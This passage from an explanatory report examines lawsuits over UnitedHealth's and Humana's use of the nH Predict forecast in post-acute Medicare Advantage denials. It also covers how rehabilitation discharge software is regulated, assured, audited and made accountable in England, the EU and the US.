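*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp and colleagues, 2026) lists the other patients. UnitedHealth allegedly stopped paying after about 14 days for Glennette Kell, 8 for Darlene Buckner and 10 for Carol Clemens. Frank Perry allegedly lost coverage during four admissions, after 10 to 19 days each time. The 100 days that Medicare Advantage patients can typically get is a maximum, so a short stay doesn't by itself show that a decision was wrong.

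Dale Tetzloff, one of the two patients in the original 2023 complaint, had a stroke, according to Taranga News' *UnitedHealth faces class action lawsuit over algorithmic care denials*, a garbled copy of STAT's reporting. The 2026 filings do not name his estate as a plaintiff.

The main statements about nH Predict have very different standing:

| Statement | Who makes it | Standing in early October 2026 |
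| --- | --- | --- |
| The forecast helps set review dates | UnitedHealth | The company's own account in court |
| Managers set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast | STAT, from internal documents | Press reporting; no court finding |
| Staff who departed from the forecast faced discipline or dismissal | The plaintiffs | Allegation; UnitedHealth denies it |
| The forecast decided coverage in place of physicians | The plaintiffs | Allegation; UnitedHealth denies it |
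| UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022 | A Senate investigation, as the plaintiffs cite it | Finding about denials, not about their cause |

The rise in denials fits the plaintiffs' theory, but UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019, the same month naviHealth took over the reviews. New staff and stricter instructions could have raised the denial rate even without nH Predict's forecasts.

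Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth denied 68% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation facilities and 73% for long-term acute care hospitals. UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict for either. If that is true, naviHealth's denial rates are highest where the program isn't used, and removing it might not reduce denials much.

### Why the contract claims survived

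In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed: breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth promises in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make claim decisions, so a court can ask whether the company kept that promise without deciding how much care anyone needed.

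The Kentucky court reached a similar result in August 2025 in the case against Humana. The patients conceded that federal law overrides three of their eight claims. MLex's *US judge allows class action claims over Humana use of AI* (2025) lists the surviving claims as breach of contract, breach of good faith, unjust enrichment and fraud. The judge reasoned that the patients' complaint is about paying premiums for an individual assessment and allegedly not getting one. Someone who never needed rehabilitation could make the same complaint. Humana calls the allegations false, according to McKnight's, a trade publication on long-term care.

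At this stage the Kentucky judge had to treat the allegations as true. Her opinion states as fact that Humana uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions, but this is the patients' allegation, not a court finding.

A ruling on the contract claim might not show whether the software works. A court could find that UnitedHealth kept or broke its promise regardless of whether the denials were medically correct or how often its physicians were wrong.

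### The March 2026 order and the timetable

UnitedHealth asked to begin with the narrow question of whether nH Predict had replaced physicians. The court refused in September 2025, as Becker's' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports. Then, on 9 March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on:

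- how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to supplant physicians
- the savings UnitedHealth expected on care after hospital when it bought naviHealth
- the pay, evaluation and discipline of coordinators and Medical Directors
- its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the program

The order left the question of whether nH Predict determines coverage for later in the case. It also excused UnitedHealth from producing the program's data, rules and source code. Outside experts may therefore learn what managers expected of the forecast without being able to test its accuracy.

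A judge later gave UnitedHealth until 29 April to produce the documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. On 1 September the court let the company amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The amendment concerned a new defence about premiums, which matters because the plaintiffs measure part of their loss as the amount they overpaid for insurance (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

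No judge has yet certified the case as a class action. Certification would let the named patients sue on behalf of everyone affected. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for requesting certification and December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. Both dates could change because the September hearing reopened the timetable.

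### Testing the alleged 90% error rate

The 2023 complaint claimed that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, and many headlines repeated it. The figure is the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a judge reversed. According to CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, the complaint also claimed that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

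Together, the two figures are little help in estimating how many denials are wrong. At these rates, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. No independent reviewer would examine the other 99,800, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to 99.98%, if all were wrong.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for denials as a whole. But a confused patient who lives alone may have an excellent case and never appeal. A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available then, because the facility may have sent better records later. The patients suing Humana allege that the insurer sometimes pays a claim to keep the case from reaching higher review.

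The 90% figure also measures denials, not the accuracy of the forecasts. A forecast can be wrong by ten days without causing a denial, and a patient whose predicted stay is ten days too long has no reason to appeal.

Federal inspectors have since published better figures, though these concern admission to a skilled nursing facility rather than ending payment. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that the 19 insurers in the review denied 12% of requests for admission in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. They reversed 97% of the appealed denials that naviHealth had issued.

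Of 1,000 such denials, patients would appeal 180 and win 171. If a reversal means an error, at least 17% of the denials were wrong, a more informative minimum than 0.18%, though as many as 99% could have been. The inspectors concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed.

This finding is not about nH Predict, which UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using for these requests in May 2023, a year before the period the data cover. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from the care providers' association LeadingAge, therefore goes too far in treating the reversals as errors by an algorithm.

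### What a random re-review would show

To estimate the true error rate, an independent body would take a random sample of all denials, including those no one had appealed. Two clinicians would apply Medicare's coverage test to the records as they stood on the day of the denial, without seeing the forecast or the insurer's decision.

If they reviewed 400 of the 100,000 denials and judged 120 to be wrong, the estimated error rate would be 30%, give or take about 4.5 percentage points. That would mean roughly 25,500 to 34,500 wrong denials, compared with the 180 known from appeals.

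The reviewers should also examine some approved stays, because an insurer that often errs in both directions has a different problem from one that errs only towards denial. They could compare denials close to the predicted discharge date with other denials to learn whether the forecast contributed. They would sometimes disagree, and they would depend on records from facilities that earn money for each extra day. Even so, they would learn more from 400 random cases than from thousands of appeals.

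The March order requires UnitedHealth to identify the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The plaintiffs' lawyers will know whom to question, but the order won't establish how many of the 300 denials were wrong.

### How an average becomes a rule for one patient

A predicted discharge date can be right on average and still be a bad rule for ending an individual patient's coverage. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of days similar patients need follows a bell curve with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 8. If payment ends on day 20 for everyone, half the patients lose coverage too early, by an average of 6.4 days.

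Staff who use the 20-day forecast only for planning can accept that some patients will stay longer and others will leave sooner. The 1% target that STAT reported would make this very difficult. For one patient, 1% of 20 days is less than five hours, so managers presumably applied the target to an average over many patients. A coordinator with 50 such patients has 1,000 forecast days and a margin of 10 days. If one patient gets pneumonia and stays 11 days longer than forecast, the coordinator exceeds that margin unless another patient leaves early.

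If all 50 patients stayed exactly as long as they needed, only about one coordinator in seven would land within 1% of even an unbiased forecast by chance. The others would have to change somebody's stay to meet the target. The forecast would then look very accurate, because staff had made the stays match it. A later version trained on these stays would learn from the changed ones too, as any model built on past discharges would.

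A physician's signature gives little protection against the use of a predicted discharge date to end payment. The physician typically sees the case after a coordinator has chosen the review date and assembled the records, and normally has not examined the patient. If the forecast is on the screen, the physician is likely to rely on it too much. Even without seeing the forecast, the physician may have an incomplete record and can't correct the pressure that brought the case forward for review.

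UnitedHealth's coordinators can approve care alone but need a physician to deny it. This safeguard makes approval the easier choice. A target for short stays would work against it, so an auditor should look at how the company evaluates its coordinators before counting physicians' signatures on denials.

### Federal and state rules

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and to judge medical necessity from each patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review any denial based on medical necessity.

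In a February 2024 memo, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, said that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay but can't end coverage on the prediction alone. The insurer has to reassess the patient before it issues the notice and show that she no longer meets the criteria. CMS proposed further rules on AI for 2026 but left them out of the final version in April 2025. The rules may have changed since, so anyone citing them in an appeal may want to check the current text.

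Under the rule, then, reaching day 20 is never a sufficient reason to stop paying. The rule is hard to enforce because the denial letter will normally give a clinical reason, whatever prompted the review. LeadingAge notes that CMS holds insurers responsible for their contractors' compliance.

Several states have gone further. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits insurers from letting AI deny care as medically unnecessary and leaves that decision to a licensed professional. Arizona, Maryland and Texas have passed related laws. These state laws give little help to Medicare Advantage patients, because federal law overrides most state rules for these plans. They matter more to younger stroke patients with other private insurance, although many large employers' plans are also exempt.

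### How to appeal

The treating therapist can help most by writing a note that directly addresses Medicare's test. The patient must need skilled nursing or skilled rehabilitation every day, and a nursing facility must be the only practical place to get it. "Making slow progress" addresses neither point. For our patient, a better note in week 5 would be: "Needs one person to help her from bed to chair. Husband cannot do this safely. Therapist changes the transfer practice daily according to fatigue and balance."

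Under the 2013 settlement in *Jimmo v. Sebelius*, Medicare covers skilled therapy that a patient needs to maintain function or slow its decline, so a plateau alone is not a reason to end coverage.

When an insurer ends coverage of a stay, the usual steps are:

1. The facility gives the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage at least two days before payment ends. She or her representative should check the date at once.
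2. She asks for a fast appeal by noon on the day before coverage ends. The appeal goes to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent reviewer whose telephone number is on the notice.
3. The insurer must then send a Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage. The therapist compares its reasons with the patient's condition that day and sends the reviewer up-to-date notes.
4. If she loses, she can ask for a second review within 60 days. After that she can go to an administrative law judge if enough money is at stake, then to the Medicare Appeals Council and finally to a federal court.

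Appealing quickly matters because a patient who stays in the facility and loses the appeal may have to pay for the days after her coverage ended. A late request is still worth making, and since 2025 patients have been able to appeal even after leaving the facility.

If the insurer refuses to approve her admission, her doctor can request an expedited appeal. The insurer must normally answer within 72 hours and, if it still refuses, send the case to an independent reviewer. Insurers reversed 95% of appealed refusals in the federal review, so a patient whose doctor supports admission has good reason to appeal.

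The therapist or family can also ask for the nH Predict report. UnitedHealth says it provides the program's information to facilities, patients and families, but the patients suing Humana allege that its staff refused such requests. If the report and the denial give the same date, that is a good reason to ask what reassessment took place, though it doesn't prove that the forecast caused the denial.

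The Humana plaintiffs also allege that after a successful appeal the insurer asked for new records and issued another denial. The patient has to appeal each new notice separately, so even after a successful appeal the therapist should keep recording why the patient still needs daily skilled care.

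## Approval, accountability and the safety case

By the end of 2025, Flok had a device certificate for its software and an NHS contract, and the company was registered as a care provider. A clinic that uses the software still has to establish for itself whether it is safe for its own patients, though a patient might reasonably assume that somebody had already checked whether it could safely discharge her.

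### Three questions that approval can blur

| Question | Who decides in England | What to ask for | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May the company sell the product? | The manufacturer, with an outside certification body for all but the lowest-risk devices. The MHRA, the UK's device regulator, enforces the rules. | Declaration of conformity, certificate and intended purpose | How well the product works with this clinic's patients |
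| May this organisation provide the care? | The Care Quality Commission | Registration and inspection reports | Whether the software's judgements are right |
| Is it safe in this clinic? | The organisation that deploys it | A safety case and a hazard log | Whether it is worth the money |

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A hazard log lists the ways the system could harm patients and what the organisation has done about each. NICE separately assesses whether the evidence justifies using the system in the NHS.

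The most useful document in the first row is often the intended purpose, the manufacturer's statement of what the device is for and who should use it. If the manufacturer states that the software "supports therapists in assessing arm movement", the certificate doesn't cover a service that lets the software end therapy. In the EU, an organisation that changes a device's intended purpose can take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

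### What a Class IIa certificate covers

Under Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health or make surgery necessary, and Class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

The class therefore depends on which errors the manufacturer and the certification body consider. Ending back-pain exercises too early seldom does lasting harm, but missing a compressed spinal nerve can. Software that ends stroke therapy on its own could arguably belong in Class IIb, so a buyer shouldn't infer its class from Flok's.

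For a Class IIa device, the certification body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines the technical documents for a representative sample of its devices. It normally returns every year. The manufacturer must also provide a clinical evaluation, but this can rely on published studies and data from similar devices, so a Class IIa certificate does not prove that anyone has run a trial of the device.

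Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, which are based on older EU directives and put much software in Class I. Under transitional arrangements, it also accepts devices with a valid EU certificate, which is why Flok's EU class matters to an NHS trust. The government has planned stricter classes for software, so a buyer should check the MHRA's current rules.

### Which AI Act date applies

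The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs outside certification. These duties therefore do not apply to a Class I product unless another part of the Act covers it.

The EU postponed the duties in July 2026 through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives two new dates:

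- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws

The second date applies to medical devices. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* notes that this date gives manufacturers 12 more months than before. The first date could still matter if a public body uses software to decide who is eligible for care, because the Act lists that use separately.

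The duties may change before 2028. Mondaq reports that the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers don't have to meet the same requirement twice. Before the Omnibus became law, Taylor Wessing described a further proposal that would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI. The Act doesn't apply in Great Britain, but a manufacturer that sells in both Great Britain and the EU will probably build one product to meet both sets of rules.

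### Decision support in the United States

American law exempts some clinical software from device regulation if a professional can check its reasoning. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices there. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, lists four conditions, and software must meet all of them:

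1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory tests.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace or direct her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

xAARA would fail the first condition, even if a therapist checked every score. The guidance treats any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image, whatever the camera was originally for. A program that only worked through PREP2 from grades a therapist had typed in might qualify for the exemption.

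The guidance includes an example close to Flok's work. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules on software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway, if the software uses their history and documented findings and a professional reviews the result. It intends to regulate similar software for acute back pain after an injury, because the patient may need immediate treatment. Software that gives its recommendations directly to patients, as Flok's does, is a device.

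Developers may find conflicting advice in two documents on the FDA's website, neither of which is legally binding. *Step 6*, an interactive guide that seems to predate the 2026 guidance, lists any risk score for a specific disease as failing the third condition. The 2026 guidance gives examples of risk scores for which the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules.

The fourth condition has a more serious weakness. It covers whether a professional can review the basis of a recommendation, but not whether she does. The guidance warns of automation bias, its term for over-reliance, and says that urgency makes it worse. But in the experiments on reviewing software, therapists accepted wrong outputs when nothing was urgent, even with an explanation in front of them. An exemption from device rules therefore does not show how many errors a department's staff will catch.

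### UpDoc's clearance

UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin through spoken or typed conversation. On 25 June 2026 the company announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software with a patient-facing large language model, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. The FDA (2025) had issued the clearance letter on 23 December 2025.

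A clinician enters the patient's treatment plan, which includes the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the rules for changing the dose. The patient reports her glucose readings, meals, symptoms and the insulin she took. A separate part of the software then calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules. DHInsights reports that the language model doesn't decide whether to change the dose. The FDA's documents describe a "Conversation Service" but don't mention a language model.

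A dose can change by no more than 20% at a time unless the clinician specifies otherwise, and repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that her plan doesn't cover, the software locks and tells her to seek medical attention.

The FDA cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to an existing insulin calculator, d-Nav, on the basis of software, cybersecurity and usability tests. The company did no clinical testing. These tests are reasonable evidence for the dose calculation, which always gives the same result from the same inputs, but they provide less reassurance about the conversation with the patient. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the software records 150, it will apply the clinician's rules correctly to the wrong number. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* reports that patients and clinicians could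 perform all critical tasks safely in the usability study, but gives no error rate for spoken readings.

The clearance also includes a plan for future changes. UpDoc may adjust certain defaults, including how many glucose readings go into an average, without a new application if the updated software passes every test. That is a modest change for insulin, but in rehabilitation software, changing how many tests go into an average could alter which patients seem to have reached a plateau, and so who is discharged. A department that buys software with such a plan should insist on being told about each change before it takes effect.

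UpDoc is therefore a precedent for software that carries out a clinician's plan for one patient. Rehabilitation software could copy the design. A therapist would set the patient's goals and the conditions for ending therapy, and the software would collect the data and stop if the patient reported anything unexpected. The precedent doesn't extend to software that decides for itself when a patient no longer needs care. A mistaken discharge is also harder to catch than a bad dose, because a diabetic patient's next glucose reading can reveal a bad dose, whereas ending therapy also ends the appointments at which someone might notice the mistake.

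### The NHS clinical safety standards

In England, two NHS standards cover safety in a particular clinic. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. Both groups must assess and control clinical risks and keep records of this work. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says manufacturers must also appoint a clinical safety officer.

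Some of the manufacturer's controls work only if the clinic carries them out. Suppose the manufacturer of a scoring program finds that the program misses trunk movement when the side camera is too far forward. The manufacturer can write "staff must check the camera position" in its safety case and consider the risk controlled. The clinic then has to mark the floor, train its staff and make sure they check the position. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, which advises on NHS technology rules, deploying organisations have the right to request the manufacturer's safety case. They should read it mainly to find the controls that the manufacturer has left to them.

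The two safety cases are a weaker check when a company provides the care with its own software, as Flok does. The company then probably writes both, so no other organisation checks the assumptions in the first. A trust that sends its patients to such a service should ask for both documents. It should also assess the parts it controls, such as which patients it refers and how they get back to its physiotherapists.

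Official sources differ on whether the standards are compulsory. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's guide for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, calls them legally required. NHS England says that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Parliament has since created powers to make standards binding on health bodies, in force since July 2025, and on IT suppliers, in force since February 2026. NHS England expects future revisions to use these powers. In the meantime, a trust can make compliance a condition of its contract.

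The current versions of the standards date from 2018, and NHS England admits that they don't adequately address AI. Its 11 focus groups in 2025 also found gaps in monitoring after launch and in how organisations work together. Most participants wanted to keep the standards mandatory, with stricter requirements for riskier systems. A consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*. The next step is a response report, which NHS England doesn't seem to have published by early October, so the 2018 versions still apply.

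### Assurance methods from York

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, helps fill the gap on AI by proposing a safety case for the whole system in which people use it. In a discharge service, that system includes the person who answers the phone when a discharged patient calls. The safety case covers safety, issues such as privacy and equity, and the trade-offs between them.

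AMLAS, an earlier York method, covers the machine-learning part. A team using it starts with what the whole system must do to be safe, derives requirements for the model, and then gathers evidence on the training data, the model, its testing and its deployment. A team applying AMLAS to xAARA would first establish what harm an unjustified ARAT score of 3 could do, then set a maximum error rate for that score. An overall accuracy of 94.2% would not be enough to meet that requirement.

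The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes using experts' knowledge to define safety rules for software that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Rehabilitation teams can use their clinicians' knowledge in the same way to define the conditions that block discharge. Clinicians write these conditions down before anyone tests the software, and a single discharge despite one of them counts as a failure, however good the average results are.

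### A worked safety case

In this invented example, a community stroke team in England wants approval for the claim "this software may end a course of arm therapy for these patients". The patients are adults who had a stroke at least six months ago and live at home. The team excludes people with aphasia, neglect or cognitive impairment, because the software depends on patients' answers and the evidence on scoring people with these conditions is limited.

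Patients perform arm tasks in front of fixed cameras at the team's clinic and answer questions about symptoms and goals each week. When the software ends therapy, the patient gets a named contact and a call from a therapist four weeks later. The software has no role in deciding whether anyone should leave hospital.

| Sub-claim | Evidence the team needs | Assumption | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
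| The software accepts only the patients described | Tests with the records of patients it should refuse | Staff record aphasia and neglect correctly | Nobody has noticed a patient's mild neglect |
| It scores their movement accurately here | The local acceptance test, with separate results for top scores | The cameras stay in place | Local therapists may miss the same compensation as the software |
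| It ends therapy only when patients have met their goals or reached a real plateau | Repeated tests on different days, and a record of each goal | The goals are up to date | A different therapy might still help |
| It stops for every red flag | Synthetic cases for every rule, and clinicians' blind assessments of patients it cleared | Patients understand the questions | Serious illness is too rare to test thoroughly |
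| Patients can return quickly if it is wrong | Trial calls, with the time from call to appointment | The patient or her family notices a problem | Some patients decline without noticing |
| Patients know that software decides and can refuse | Consent records, and waiting times for both options | A therapist is available | Patients accept the software to avoid a queue |

The claim holds only if all six sub-claims do. If the sub-claims are independent and the team is 95% confident in each, it can be only about 74% confident in the whole claim. A seventh document about scoring accuracy would help little if nobody has tested the phone line. The team should work on the weakest sub-claim.

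The fourth row is the hardest to support. If clinicians assess 300 patients whom the software has cleared and find no missed red flag, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. They would need about 3,000 patients to lower that limit to 1 in 1,000, and a small stroke service could take decades to see that many. The safety case must therefore rely partly on controls that work even when the software misses something, such as clear instructions on when to call an ambulance.

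On the evidence published so far, the team should reject the claim. Outside clinicians disagreed with about a third of xAARA's top scores, and current forecasts don't estimate what a patient would gain from more therapy. The team could more easily support the narrower claim that the software may propose ending therapy if a therapist who has examined the patient makes the decision.

### Three entries in the hazard log

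NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires a log that follows each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with dates or version numbers. These three entries give the core of what the stroke team might write:

| | Missed red flag | False plateau | Compensation scored as recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | The patient has a new weakness, but puts it down to tiredness and answers "no" to the symptom question | Random error or missing sessions hide a real gain | The trunk is out of view, or the model learned from lenient scores |
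| Harm | Late treatment of a second stroke, with permanent disability or death | Therapy ends while the patient is still improving | Therapy ends although she still can't straighten her elbow to reach |
| Control | Plain questions about specific changes. Any unexpected answer blocks discharge and alerts a clinician, who calls the same day. The patient has written emergency advice. | At least four tests on different days at each end. No plateau unless the data rule out a gain that matters. A therapist considers a different therapy first. | No score without a clear view of the trunk. A therapist checks every top score that counts towards discharge. |
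| Evidence | Blind assessments of cleared patients, and response times for alerts | Repeat tests of stable patients, and a trial run on past patients who went on to improve | Blind local scoring of the 3s, with their error rate reported separately |

Listing a therapist's check as a control doesn't remove the hazard. If a patient has six scores of 3 that should be 2 and the therapist catches 60% of the errors, an average of 2.4 unjustified scores will remain. Requiring a clear view of the trunk is a stronger control because the software can enforce it every time, although it doesn't help if the model learned from lenient scores.

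Controls can also create new hazards. If the software blocks discharge after every unexpected answer, staff may get 30 alerts a day and start dismissing them without calling. The team should estimate the number of alerts from a trial run and check that it has enough staff to respond, including on Friday afternoons. If it doesn't, the log should not count the same-day call as a control.

### Who is accountable when no physiotherapist sees the patient

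The Chartered Society of Physiotherapy has published 46 principles on AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) principles in action* states that physiotherapists should remain accountable for how AI is applied in care, that AI should never replace their clinical judgement, and that there should always be a clear route to human review. The society says that companies delivering AI services can also apply the principles, and that buyers can use them as a checklist.

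These principles fit software that advises a therapist in the room. Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2024) describe an example in *Distribution of Responsibility During the Usage of AI-Based Exoskeletons*, a robotic arm support for stroke patients. The device sends its measurements and suggestions to the therapist, who discusses them with the patient, reaches her own conclusion and makes the final decision with the patient's approval. The paper is a discussion without results, but it is clear who makes the decision and what she knows at the time.

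Accountability is much less clear when Flok's software discharges a patient whom no physiotherapist has seen. The referring GP didn't make the decision, and Flok's clinicians may never have opened the record. The CSP's principle could mean that such a service is unacceptable, or that a physiotherapist should answer for the service as a whole. The society's document doesn't specify which, though it does mention manufacturers' responsibility for detecting red flags in services with no human involvement.

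The second reading is workable if the physiotherapist has real control. She can answer for the discharge rule, the choice of patients and the checks on past decisions, but not for whether one particular patient's back left the chair. The service should publish her name and let her stop automated discharges without asking the sales team, because without that authority she would be only formally accountable.

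Requiring a clinician to sign every discharge may change who gets the blame without making discharge safer. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers in York and Bradford, warns that the usual model of AI support could reduce clinicians to a "sense check" while leaving them legally responsible. A physiotherapist who has to sign 40 discharges in an hour has 90 seconds for each. She can't watch the recordings in that time, so her signature would mostly protect the company.

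### Who might pay for a mistake

The CSP calls liability for AI "emerging and not fully established". Its own insurance policy for members doesn't specifically address AI, though the society considers the use of AI to be within the scope of physiotherapy practice. It lists app developers, manufacturers, clinicians and even patients among those who may be liable. In English law, much would depend on what went wrong. Suppose our patient has a second stroke that the service misses, and she then loses the use of her arm:

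| What went wrong | Who might be liable | What is unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software had no question about new weakness | The maker, for a defective product or negligent design | Whether software alone counts as a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 |
| The clinic enrolled her although the maker had excluded patients like her | The provider, for negligent use | How much a provider may rely on a device certificate |
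| A physiotherapist saw the alert and dismissed it | The physiotherapist, though her employer would usually pay | What a reasonable clinician does with 30 alerts a day |
| She didn't report the weakness | Possibly nobody, or the patient may get less compensation | Whether the service should have expected her to miss it |

A court would also have to choose a standard for software that acts alone. It could ask whether a competent physiotherapist would have noticed the weakness, or whether the company tested its software as carefully as a competent developer would. The company could meet the second standard but not the first. The patient has to show that earlier treatment would have saved her arm, and she will need the software's records to do it. The contract should therefore require the company to keep a record of each decision, its inputs and the software version, even if the trust later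 changes supplier.

A new EU Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, but not in Great Britain. In the United States, McGuireWoods advises providers to define where automated action stops and a physician must step in, and to review their malpractice cover and vendor contracts. NHS trusts could usefully do the same, because a contract can settle who pays even where the law is uncertain.

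### Consent and a real choice

Under the CSP's principles, patients should give informed consent before a service uses AI in their care and understand how it affects their treatment. A patient who agrees to use an app for exercises has not agreed to let the app end treatment. A service could tell patients, "A computer program will decide when your therapy ends. You can ask a therapist to decide instead, now or at any time." A patient with aphasia may need pictures or a conversation to understand this, and some patients will need a clinician to assess whether they can make the choice.

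UK data protection law restricts significant decisions that software makes alone using health data, and requires safeguards such as a way to contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Ending a course of therapy would very likely count as significant. Consent to treatment doesn't automatically satisfy these rules, so a provider should get legal advice on its basis for automated discharge before introducing it.

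The society's principles are less consistent on choice. One says that patients should be offered care without AI if they prefer it, while another adds "where possible". The second also says that refusing AI should not compromise a patient's access to care. That is hard to achieve if the app is available today and the wait for a physiotherapist is, say, 18 weeks. A trust can't make both options equally fast immediately, but it can keep a patient's place in the queue while she tries the app. If she then disagrees with the software's decision to discharge her, she won't have to rejoin the queue at the back.

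## Checking discharge decisions after the software is in use

A safety case depends mostly on tests done before the software has judged many real patients. *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, from the MHRA's test programme for AI devices, concludes that controlled testing alone doesn't represent real-world performance well enough, and that monitoring should be part of the design from the start. A service can limit the harm from unexpected problems by handing discharge decisions to the software in stages, and then checking a sample of those decisions for as long as the software makes them.

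### From a silent run to automated discharge

The service starts with a silent run, in which the software assesses real patients and stores the results. Therapists discharge people as before, without seeing those results. An FDA discussion paper from August 2026 lists silent runs among possible tests for devices that use generative AI, according to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*.

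A silent run can show what happens to patients whose therapists continue therapy when the software would have ended it. That evidence is lost once the software controls discharge. Suppose the software would have discharged 400 patients, and therapists kept 60 of them in therapy. If 20 of the 60 then gained more than the minimal detectable change, random error would explain only one or two of those gains. Some patients might have improved without therapy, so a therapist still has to look at each case, but a result like this should stop the rollout.

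Next, the software proposes discharges and a therapist confirms each one, after recording her own view. This tests things that a silent run can't, such as whether anyone answers when a discharged patient calls. But the confirmations also need checking. Marcus Schabacker, head of the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, made this point about X-rays, as reported in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). Requiring a clinician to look at the image doesn't tell the hospital how often she catches a serious error. A rehabilitation service can measure how often its therapists catch such errors by planting a few records of patients who clearly weren't ready for discharge, after telling therapists that it will do so from time to time.

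Only then does the software discharge patients itself, while therapists audit a sample. The pass marks in this table are assumed:

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | What reverses the step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent run | At most 3 premature discharges among 400 that the software would have made, and none despite a blocking condition | The maker corrects the software and the run starts again |
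| Therapist confirms every discharge | The same result in 400 new proposals. Therapists catch at least 9 of 10 planted cases. | A proposal despite a blocking condition, or a change that affects the software's judgements: back to the silent run |
| Software discharges, therapists audit a sample | None, but the audit continues | The stopping rule: back to confirmation |

These marks assume that the service will tolerate a premature discharge rate of up to 2%. Three in 400 is the highest count that gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%. During the confirmation stage, staff should count every mistaken discharge proposal, including those the therapist stopped, because nobody will stop such proposals after that stage.

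A service doesn't have to reach the last stage, and the stroke team in the worked safety case should stay at the second.

British regulators may eventually require something similar. In September 2026, a national commission recommended authorising new AI devices in stages, starting with well-prepared providers and extra risk controls (HTN, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). The MHRA has accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, but this does not immediately change the law (Burges Salmon, *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring*, 2026).

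### Drawing the audit sample

Someone independent of the supplier should draw the audit cases at random from the full list of discharges. The sample has to include discharges where the software was confident, because they are usually the majority and can contain most of the errors. Staff can still examine a larger share of the doubtful ones, as in this invented example:

| Software's confidence | Discharges | Audited | Premature in the audit | Estimated premature in total |
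| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 900 | 200 | 2 | 9 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 7 | 14 |

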